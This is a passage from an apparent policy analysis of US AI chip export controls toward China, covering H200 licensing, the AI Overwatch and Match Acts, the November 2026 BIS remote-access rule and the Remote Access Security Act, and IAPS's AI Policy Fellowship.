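None of the approved chips had shipped by May, as Lau and colleagues report, and in July a US official still described exports as "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At IAPS's implied price that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the cap. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* points out that the sales figure also covers Hopper products other than the H200. On 17 November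 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping any licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Beijing had been blocking most of the imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong until China allowed them into the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The stockpile figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales yet, or the true number may be much lower.

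The predicted surge in Chinese computing power therefore did not happen. IAPS had calculated what China could do with the chips, but Beijing mostly refused to let them in. A contributor to CFR's discussion of the December decision had already noted early reports that China might reject the H200, as it had the H20. CNAS wrote in January that customs officers had reportedly been turning H200s away while officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary".

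IAPS's warning about military links has more support. Tencent and Alibaba, whose purchases Commerce approved, are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times investigation that found firms tied to suppliers of China's military among the approved buyers and server assemblers. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at CFR, questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review. This evidence suggests that the conditions excluded fewer buyers than their wording implied, though it doesn't prove that the Chinese military used an exported H200.

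### From the Gain AI Act to the AI Overwatch Act

Senator Banks's Gain AI Act of 2025 would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. Nvidia and the White House got it removed from that year's defence bill, but the H200 rule later included a weaker version of the idea, under which the exporter promises that sales to China won't delay American orders. BIS can't check that promise, so it protects American buyers much less than a legal right to buy first would.

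By the time Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he was saying that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks asked how he could now favour a bill that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against. Eastland reports that Huang said he didn't know the bill's details and didn't recall calling it "detrimental" to the country.

The AI Overwatch Act takes a more direct approach and would ban certain sales. A House committee approved it in January 2026, the same month BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review. The bill had still not become law when the Nvidia scandal revived interest in it and legislators circulated a revised text in November.

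Accounts of the revised bill differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Eastland, writing three days later, describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern. They may have been describing different drafts. Both mention limits on remote access, and Eastland attributes that language to Senator Dave McCormick.

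According to Eastland, the bill would not restrict the H200, because it is a generation older than Blackwell. Senator Warren's summary of the package, "Don't send chips to China", is therefore much broader than the measure she was supporting. Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips, so the bill would mostly turn his current position into law. A law would still matter, because Nvidia once asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, and without a statute a president could agree at any time.

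IAPS had identified this gap in a January memo, warning that no law prevented the administration from extending the H200 policy to Blackwell and to Rubin, the generation after that. IAPS also noted that Congress was already considering several bills to limit chip exports, so the idea of limiting them by law did not originate with the memo. IAPS later recommended that the government "limit licensing of H200 exports", which would go further than the bill Eastland describes.

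The link to the Gain AI Act is even weaker. IAPS does not claim credit for either bill in its review of 2025, and the quantities in its H200 work came from CNAS and IFP, so a senator's staff could have consulted those groups directly. The analyses gave supporters of a ban a short, readable case for it, but there is no public sign that this work shaped the text.

### How AI chips are made

A ban on selling chips achieves less if China can make its own. IAPS has published background on chipmaking, including "How AI Chips Are Made", a blog post adapted from a report by Grunewald and Christopher Phenicie. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* is IAPS's fullest discussion of the policy.

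Chips are made on wafers, which are thin disks of silicon. Over hundreds of steps, dozens of different machines add and remove material to build patterns of circuits and wires. Lithography machines print those patterns. The manufacturer cuts the finished wafer into many dies and, for an AI chip, packages a processor die with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. An H200 needs one processor die and six memory stacks, so a shortage of either can stop production.

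Machines account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10 billion to $20 billion it costs to build a new chip factory. The most expensive machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML sells them for up to nearly $400 million each. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China, three years before the US introduced its main chip controls.

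Several overlapping controls now apply to chipmaking equipment. BIS requires licences for particular machines, for any equipment going to buyers such as Huawei, and for equipment that a factory is likely to use to make advanced AI chips. The foreign direct product rule extends these requirements to machines that Japanese or Dutch companies make with American technology, and Japan and the Netherlands also have their own controls. More than forty states coordinate controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but new restrictions are difficult to agree because decisions require consensus and Russia is a member.

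IAPS calls these controls "highly effective". It expects China to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as many AI chips as American companies in 2026, and says that China has caught up only in simpler work such as packaging and testing. According to CFR's figures, even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, far more than most forecasts, they would provide about 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. By the same ratio, the 300,000 to 700,000 chips in the forecasts CNAS used would provide roughly 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

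Export controls probably don't explain the whole gap between Chinese chipmakers and TSMC. Even competitors that can buy any machine they want are far behind TSMC, so China would have had much of that gap to close even without the controls.

IAPS also describes two gaps in the controls. China can still buy older ASML machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which can make advanced chips, though more slowly and less efficiently. Huawei has also used networks of affiliated companies to get equipment it can't buy under its own name, and BIS can't easily inspect the factories because it needs permission from the Chinese authorities.

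IAPS trusts the export controls on EUV machines most, because China never received any and ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to turn the technology into a commercial product. But CNAS had already noted a Reuters report that China had apparently built a prototype. A prototype is far from a machine that can run all day in a factory, but a second developer that already knows the method works may need less time than ASML did.

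### The Match Act

Congress addressed chipmaking machines in the Match Act. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments for tighter controls. The administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself, according to Eastland. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron would be the most affected. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

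An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped companies like ASML from servicing certain machines that China already has. This was potentially the bill's most powerful clause, because China relies on lithography machines it has already imported, which a ban on new sales wouldn't affect. Under the version that congressional leaders approved by 4 December, companies could still do this work with US permission. Eastland calls the change a small win for equipment makers. The size of the win depends on how many requests the administration approves. It could refuse them all or approve most of them, as it did with licences for hundreds of thousands of H200 chips.

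IAPS had recommended working with allies to tighten equipment controls, which is also the first stage of the Match Act, but this was a common position. In *Protecting the Foundation*, for example, McGuire (2025) argued for stronger equipment controls at a House subcommittee hearing in November 2025 on loopholes in the rules for chipmaking tools. Representative Huizenga, who had introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act, chaired the hearing. The bill's general aim therefore doesn't show whether IAPS had a part in it, and IAPS's explainer doesn't mention the bill's most distinctive feature, its treatment of servicing.

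A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a foreign factory to make it, so it doesn't need its own machines. BIS's November 2026 rule restricts this too. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Chinese companies' orders from Samsung or TSMC for advanced chips above a certain performance level now need a US licence, whereas the rules previously relied on the companies' own screening. Samsung and TSMC reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences.

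### Does denial work?

IAPS and its allies argue that China's chip shortage is real and that controls prolong it. According to CNAS, Chinese AI companies describe the shortage as their main obstacle. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that DeepSeek was still running most of its service on Western hardware in mid-2025. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices show strong demand, though the H200 price also reflects both Beijing's import restrictions and Washington's controls.

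Critics including Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and Chatham House, a research institute in London, argue that denying China this technology speeds up its development of substitutes or does not target the sources of AI progress. The evidence on the two objections differs.

The first objection is that every chip Nvidia can't sell is a potential order for Huawei, which can spend the money on improving its chips. This is also the main commercial argument for the H200 policy. Events in 2026 weaken it, because Beijing kept most H200s out even when Washington was willing to allow the sales. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy*, describe a debate in China over whether to buy the chips and develop faster or refuse them for the sake of self-reliance. In July Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow fewer than 200,000,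 for training only, and wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors. If Beijing protects Huawei whatever Washington does, selling chips to China won't do much to slow Huawei down.

Critics can reply that American export controls gave China's government good reason not to depend on American chips, since its companies lost access to them overnight. Years of controls, they could argue, may have made this attitude permanent. This is plausible but very hard to test. But Chinese companies don't fully share their government's caution. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that remained legal to export, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

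The second objection is based on DeepSeek's success with limited hardware. Export controls can't stop companies from thinking of ways to adapt. SemiAnalysis gives examples from Chinese companies, such as processing many users' requests together and dividing the stages of answering a request between different groups of chips.

In testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to hold China back, but he rejected the idea that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time to train its V3 model, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Many claims that advanced AI had become cheap relied on that figure, but it leaves out hundreds of experiments that came before the final training run. DeepSeek also used Nvidia's H800s, so V3 is a poor example of what China can do without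 American chips.

Controls also have drawbacks. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. The direct loss to Nvidia from stopping H200 sales looks modest. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the $2.4 billion at about 2 per cent of the company's quarterly revenue. ASML, which makes a fifth of its sales in China, has much more to lose, so equipment controls burden an ally more than the H200 ban burdens Nvidia.

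Both sides also choose their comparisons carefully. IAPS cites both a 250 per cent increase in China's new computing power, which sounds decisive, and Chinese production at 1 to 2 per cent of the American level, which sounds hopeless. Combined with CNAS's estimate of Chinese production, these figures mean that a full quota of H200s would have raised China's new supply to between about 3 and 7 per cent of what American companies produce in a year. CNAS itself says that the US lead would keep growing if American computing power continued to triple each year and exports to China stayed fixed. The H200 sales would have mattered a great deal to Chinese developers, but China would still have been behind the United States.

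Whether that is acceptable depends on what the controls are for. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticizes Washington for never settling on what result it wants or how to measure success. Many supporters of the controls want the largest possible lead for a few years, and if that is the aim, even 900,000 older chips are worth withholding. The case for selling them is stronger if the aim is to keep China buying American technology for decades, but that requires Beijing's cooperation, which Washington didn't get in 2026.

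Equipment controls are easier to defend than chip controls under either aim. Someone who wants to sell China chips so that it won't build its own should also want to make building them difficult, and easy access to ASML's machines would make it easier. The substitution argument applies to equipment too, since China is trying to replace the entire foreign supply chain for chipmaking tools. But a Chinese developer can switch from Nvidia to Huawei as soon as Huawei has chips to sell, while a factory that can't get lithography machines has to wait until someone develops replacements.

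## Renting chips abroad: remote access and cloud rules

A Chinese developer that can't buy enough advanced chips can rent them instead. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could legally buy Nvidia H100s, and the developer's engineers could log in from Hangzhou to train their model on them. Using a data centre's chips over a network like this is called remote access. Because the chips never enter China, no smuggling has taken place, and a location check would find nothing wrong. In its memo on securing advanced US chips, IAPS recommends that the US government prohibit remote access to controlled chips.

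### Why a law about exports misses it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology. The law firm Freshfields explains that BIS's regulations generally don't cover remote access unless somebody also exports a controlled item. A cloud company sends its customers the results of calculations, while the chips stay where they are. BIS took this view in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014.

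As BIS tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, demand for advanced AI chips fell there and rose in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers, according to The National Law Review. In October 2023, BIS restricted the export of chips to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It didn't say whether this included chips that a Chinese company only rented time on.

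Some of the Chinese companies renting chips were very large. In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis named TikTok's owner ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

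BIS first tried warnings, issuing a policy statement in May 2025 on cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese firms. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises it. Under the statement, anyone supplying chips to such a cloud company should treat the training as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. A foreign company that trained a model that could support those uses risked being added to the Entity List. Ordinary commercial renting was unaffected, apart from the extra checks.

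BIS later clarified that sellers still needed licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, even though it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* notes that genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the regulations could keep using the chips they had.

### How much computing power is involved

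IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill to close the gap, cites an analysis by The Substrate which found that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. IAPS calculates that this would increase China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. The 670,000 figure is nearly five times Grunewald and Fist's central estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024, so if both estimates are roughly right, renting matters far more than smuggling.

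The brief's main text is worded less carefully than its endnote. It describes an increase of "at least 60 percent" from the minimum that China is reportedly using, while the endnote gives "about 60 percent", and only if the reports are correct.

The percentage is also hard to reconcile with the institute's work on the H200. If 670,000 H100s are 60 per cent of what China already has, China has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. That is three times the baseline of at most 356,000 behind IAPS's 250 per cent claim for H200 sales, even though the H100 and H200 have the same processor. The larger baseline is the more believable measure of all the chips China can use, and on that baseline a full quota of H200s would have added about 80 per cent. The numbers of chips are therefore a better basis than the two percentages for comparing the danger of renting with the danger of sales.

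### What the Remote Access Security Act would do

The Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations, but it would have to write a rule before any restriction took effect.

The two chambers define the new power very differently. The House text, the *Remote Access Security Act*, covers access by any "foreign person" over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary decides that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The access can be deliberate, reckless or negligent. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed about planned rules, including their likely effect on the economy, but wouldn't need the committees' approval.

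The Senate bill, S. 3519, is much narrower. It covers only governments, companies and people connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also applies only to items on the Commerce Control List and to one type of cloud service.

IAPS thinks the limit on cloud services is a mistake. Its brief uses the categories of the National Institute of Standards and Technology:

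- **Infrastructure as a service.** The customer rents the machines and installs its own software on them.
- **Platform as a service.** The provider also supplies and manages the tools, and the customer brings its own programs and data.
- **Software as a service.** The customer uses a finished application, such as a chatbot.

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure. IAPS points out that a company blocked from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, so it offers the Senate committee a replacement definition that also covers managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

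Suppose a Hangzhou company wants to use a cloud provider's H100s. The table shows whether BIS would have the power to require a licence for each service.

| What the company does | Senate bill | IAPS's amendment | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents servers and installs its own training software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads its data to the provider's managed training platform | No | Yes | Yes |
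| Uses a finished American chatbot | No | Probably no | Apparently yes |

Under the Senate bill, the company could cancel its server rental, move to the managed platform and finish training the same model without a licence. IAPS's amendment would sensibly stop that, because the chips do the same work whoever manages the software.

The amendment is less clear about running models. Someone who pays to use a finished model over a network could be said to "operate" it, so the amendment might cover some of the software that IAPS meant to leave for a separate decision. "Operate" could also mean only running one's own model, which is probably what IAPS intended.

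### When the software is the AI model

IAPS also discusses how these definitions would affect American AI models themselves. It cites a letter from the Commerce Secretary, who told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence users and restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the United States. That phrase doesn't obviously cover a person abroad typing questions into a model that stays on an American server. Anthropic shut off access anyway, so IAPS assumes the company read the letter as covering remote use.

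If Congress includes software as a service, as the House apparently did, BIS would gain clear authority to decide who may use an American model. IAPS's proposed text recommends including only platforms, but IAPS doesn't rule out going further. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS can and can't control, so that the executive branch relies less on powers written for other purposes.

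That is a reasonable argument for legislating, though it would mean covering a lot in a bill about rented chips. Congress would find it easier to agree on the chips first, because restricting a few thousand large computing contracts affects far fewer people than restricting an application used around the world.

### Making policy stricter in steps

In *Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework*, IAPS argues that Chinese developers and large cloud companies are already renting American compute on the scale of the most advanced AI projects. It recommends that BIS publish a rule on cloud compute, and it proposes a framework for tightening policy as needed.

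In May 2025, the government issued guidance asking suppliers to look out for dangerous uses. In November 2026, BIS adopted a rule requiring cloud companies to get a licence for their largest Chinese contracts. IAPS goes further in its memo on securing chips, recommending a ban, which would end that business.

A developer in Hangzhou might rent 500 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, to train a customer-service model. Under the 2025 guidance, the suppliers and the cloud company would check for military or weapons links, and the developer could go ahead if they found none. The November 2026 rule would also allow the rental, because 500 chips is below its threshold. If the developer then rented 300 more in a linked data centre in Indonesia, it would cross the threshold and the cloud company would need a licence. Under a ban, the developer couldn't rent any of these chips.

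Each step places a heavier burden on the cloud company. Guidance adds some background checks, a licence requirement adds delay and the risk of losing its biggest Chinese customers, and a ban cuts off all its Chinese customers. A government that moves in steps can find out how much Chinese companies are renting before it decides whether to impose a ban. But moving in steps also warns those companies, and they can use the time to train their models or look for other suppliers.

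### The rule of November 2026

The new rule applies to chips and the servers that contain them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to or for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a measure of computing speed that BIS also used in its H200 rule.

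The threshold is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Each chip therefore counts for roughly 16,000 units. At that rate, the Hangzhou developer's 500 chips come to about 8 million units, and 800 chips come to about 12.8 million.

Linked data centres count together if they share resources or workloads, so a provider can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster between two buildings. BIS's rule also covers access through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is needed when a customer uses the access to train or supply models for companies from restricted countries, so a Singapore start-up couldn't rent the chips, train a model and hand it to a Chinese client without one.

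The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, a group of 22 that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule has no exemption for foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of American parts.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Providers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

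The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. All chip shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences, but BIS exempts American-owned recipients and requires monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies.

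The exemption for American-owned recipients doesn't remove the limit on Chinese customers. An American cloud company can import chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but it needs a licence to provide ByteDance with computing power above that limit there.

### What the threshold lets through

If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, they would have to spread them over nearly 900 clusters to stay below the limit, so the rule should affect most of the largest contracts.

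The threshold still allows a patient developer to do serious work without a licence. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run used 2.788 million hours of chip time on chips similar to the H100, which would take about five months on 750 chips. Earlier experiments would add to that time, and V3 is now an old model.

Running a finished model is easier to split across sites than training one. A Chinese company could legally serve customers from ten unconnected data centres with 700 chips each if BIS counts each site separately. But BIS might count them together, because the definition of "linked" includes sites that balance workloads between them.

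The exception for recommender systems could also be important. ByteDance, one of the biggest known renters, makes much of its money from recommending videos. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so a provider that wants to rely on the exception will need to know which one the customer is doing.

Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as applying to operators of chips at data centres outside the United States. The rule probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips haven't been exported. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that company, because it applies to users who are in a different place from the chips, wherever the chips are.

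### Can BIS do this without a new law?

BIS claims that the ban on exporting chips "for an entity" in China has covered rented computing power since 2023. The National Law Review scorns this claim, because many companies in China and South-East Asia thought they were obeying the law and are now learning that they may have been breaking it for three years. The rule also calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", which sounds more like a new restriction than an old one.

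BIS's position is strongest for new shipments. It has long restricted exports based on what the recipient will do with the goods, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such use. It had also attached conditions on remote use to a licence before, in the January H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026), which required Chinese buyers to screen their customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

The harder case is a data centre that already owns its chips and takes on a large Chinese customer. The owner needs BIS's permission even though no hardware moves. According to WilmerHale, this appears to extend BIS's authority to a service. A company challenging the rule could cite BIS's earlier advice that such services weren't covered, and BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act.

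According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale also takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. That makes the rule more politically fragile, since the agency that has to enforce it may not have wanted it.

### What Congress has done

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act on 29 April 2024. It reached the Senate and was referred to the Banking Committee, according to POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* (2024). Lawler introduced a new version in the next Congress, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the same Senate committee, where it was still pending according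 to Latham & Watkins (2026).

The bill isn't one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders reportedly agreed to attach to the defence act in December 2026. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it separately or negotiators add it to the act.

Congress may still limit remote access by law through the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the package and reportedly includes Senator McCormick's language on the subject. The final text was still unpublished on 4 December. If it gives BIS general authority over cloud services, it would settle much of the legal argument about the November rule. If it covers only the chips that the Act keeps from China, BIS might still have to rely on its disputed powers to regulate remote access to older models such as the H200.

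### How closely the rule follows IAPS

IAPS asked BIS for a cloud compute rule, and BIS issued one. The rule also addresses the weakness IAPS found in the Senate bill. It counts the computing power a Chinese company can use and covers models trained on the company's behalf, so the company couldn't avoid the rule by moving from rented servers to a managed platform.

The details differ more. BIS doesn't use the three service categories, and the rule doesn't define "remote access". It covers AI chips and servers with their related software and technology, whereas IAPS wanted the Act to give BIS authority over remote access to anything on the Commerce Control List. BIS requires licenses for large contracts but not small ones, which is milder than the ban in IAPS's memo. IAPS had looked to a change in the law to secure BIS's authority, but the administration acted without one.

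IAPS's brief can't have shaped the House bill, because the House had already passed the text it discusses. The brief could have influenced the rule, but so could many others. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Remote Access Security Act and ENFORCE Act*, a coalition letter, supported giving BIS this power and pointed to the growth of chip imports in Singapore. IAPS has worked with the foundation, whose researcher Samuel Hammond co-wrote Grunewald's article on BIS's budget. FDD Action (2026), which had also backed the Chip Security Act, endorsed the remote access bill on 25 June. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the bill's passage.

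BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang briefly resigned over the Megaspeed scandal. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions that Congress would soon investigate the administration's approach to chip diversion. These circumstances strongly explain the rule's timing, and the rule has no specific mechanism that comes only from IAPS, so the case for the institute's influence is weaker here than for the landmark clause in the Chip Security Act.

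### Lost business and customer checks

Cloud companies in South-East Asia stand to lose the most, because many of their data centres exist to serve Chinese customers. Katten warns that the rule could affect anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies such a data centre. The rule spares small customers and lets providers apply for licences to serve large ones, but a company that borrowed money to build a data centre for one Chinese tenant has no guarantee that BIS will grant one.

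The checks also go further down the supply chain than an ordinary export check, because a server maker has to ask about the data centre's customers, including who ultimately owns them. A refusal to answer is at least a warning sign, and Katten advises that the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use, so it can't safely ship.

A cloud company may not want to show its customer list to a supplier, particularly one that also sells to its competitors. Ownership can be checked without looking at a customer's data, but the exception for recommender systems and the restriction on training models for Chinese clients depend on what the customer is computing. The provider must either trust what the customer says or monitor its work more closely than many customers would accept.

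Without such checks, though, the rule would be easy to evade. A Chinese company could rent through a shell company in Singapore, just as smugglers have bought chips through shell companies in Malaysia. Foreign governments may supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help officials find large clusters, but not identify who was renting them.

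Latham & Watkins expects the Remote Access Security Act could substantially increase the compliance burden on companies that operate in the cloud. IAPS shares part of this concern. It warns in its brief that an overly broad law could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services", which is why it keeps the definitions limited. The House bill offers some protection by requiring the Commerce Secretary to find a serious risk first, but a determined Secretary could probably meet that requirement.

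### Would Chinese companies turn to Huawei?

Critics of chip controls argue that every restriction sends business to Chinese suppliers, and the argument also applies to rented chips. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent H100s in Johor might rent Huawei processors at home, and a Malaysian data centre might install Huawei chips to keep its Chinese customers.

For now, Huawei can't replace that much capacity, because the equivalent of 670,000 H100s is more processing power than even IFP's high estimate of a year's Chinese chip production. BIS has also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, which should discourage data centres that want to keep buying from Nvidia. But the warning can do little to deter data centres inside China, and the argument will get stronger if Huawei's output grows.

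Renting also gives the United States more control than selling does. IAPS opposed H200 sales partly because BIS can't see what happens to a chip in China or switch it off after a violation. Both problems are smaller when the chip is in Malaysia, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at once and officials have a better chance of inspecting the building. By that reasoning, licences with customer checks make more sense for rented chips than for exported ones. IAPS's recommendation of a complete ban therefore needs a stronger defence than its case against the H200.

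The best defence of cloud rules is that a developer can keep a model it has trained on rented chips. If a Chinese company trains a model in Johor and copies it to Hangzhou, the cloud company can cancel the contract but can't take the model back.

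## The fellowship: selection, work and careers

Tao Burga and Bruna Avellar, who co-wrote two of the papers on securing and tracking AI chips, came to IAPS as fellows. The institute's AI Policy Fellowship pays people to spend three months on a policy project with a mentor. Most fellows go on to work elsewhere, so the program could spread IAPS's ideas in a way that wouldn't show up when comparing its reports with bills.

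### The programme for spring 2027

The next round runs from 22 February to 14 May 2027 and has up to 45 places, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington, where they meet their supervisors, learn about AI systems and policy, and attend round tables and briefings. They spend the other ten weeks working from the institute's offices in Washington or London, or from home.

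Fellows on the research track write something publishable, supervised by a researcher at IAPS or a partner organisation. The applied track is for people who would rather do practical policy work, such as running workshops, drafting memos or helping assess grant applications. IAPS recommends it to officials, event organisers and grantmakers who want to move into AI policy. On both tracks, most fellows join their supervisor's existing work, and only a few bring their own project.

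The stipend is $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 for anyone based in Washington or London. The fellowship lasts three months, which is often too short, and more than half of the last cohort extended theirs by 4 to 12 weeks.

### How it has changed

The first call, in 2024, offered ten places, according to Net Impact's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship*. IAPS took 12 people. The 2025 call added a senior grade and the option of staying in Washington throughout, according to NGOBOX's *Applications Invited for IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*. Rutgers posted the 2026 call on a careers page.

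| Round | Fellows | Stipend | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | 12 | $15,000 | Remotely, after two weeks in Washington |
| September to November 2025 | 29 | $15,000 or $22,000 | Washington or remotely |
| June to August 2026 | 28 listed | $15,000 or $22,000 | Washington or remotely |
| February to May 2027 | Up to 45 | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in an office city | Washington, London or remotely |

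IAPS also changed how it presented itself to applicants. *AI Policy Fellowship*, On Think Tanks' notice for the 2024 round, described it as a group of "aspiring wonks" trying to work out which risks from advanced AI mattered most. The 2025 call opened with America's lead in AI and its importance for national security. The key fields for 2027 include chip export controls, verification technology and cyberattacks that use AI.

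The share of senior fellows has also grown, from 5 of the 27 people in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* to 10 of the 28 in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. The 2026 group included a Marine Corps pilot, a retired army officer who had taught philosophy at West Point, and a former senior UNESCO official. At least nine of the 2026 fellows had worked for a national government or its armed forces, up from about five the year before.

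### Twenty-nine from 5,600

In 2025 IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, about 0.5 per cent. Its published list has 27 names, perhaps because some fellows withdrew or preferred not to be listed.

For the 2027 round, applicants had until 27 September 2026 to fill in a form that takes about 45 minutes. They list their experience, rank the AI policy issues that motivate them, write briefly about their research interests and career goals, and draft a reply to a policy conversation, according to *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship 2027 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026). The form ends with 15 minutes of timed reasoning questions. Applicants who pass this stage complete a written task and a short recorded interview, and finalists have a live interview in November. IAPS planned to choose fellows by early December. Mentors can still refuse to work with a particular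 fellow.

The 2024 process was slower and in one respect stricter. Applicants could spend up to two hours on written answers, which IAPS judged mostly without knowing who had written them, and its hiring staff declined to meet candidates. This was good protection against favouring friends. IAPS did not promise similar anonymity in its 2027 call. Some of the change is understandable, since reading 5,600 forms for ten minutes each would take more than 900 hours.

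The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, runs a similar but larger programme. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 81 fellows in 2025, though its director's introduction gives 74. GovAI received 18,000 applications, so its acceptance rate was also about 0.5 per cent or a little lower. Its three-month fellowship in Washington paid $18,000, according to GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*. IAPS now offers its ordinary fellows the same amount.

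Rates this low show that a lot of people want to work in AI policy. They are weak evidence of the quality of the training, especially when an application takes less than an hour and people can apply to both programmes.

### From project to job

Burga had recently graduated from Brown University when he joined the first cohort. According to IAPS's *Tao Burga*, he had co-led a student AI safety group and written a thesis on AI in nuclear command systems, but none of the earlier research listed there was about chips. As a fellow, he worked on chip security features and co-wrote a CNAS working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which IAPS announced in February 2025.

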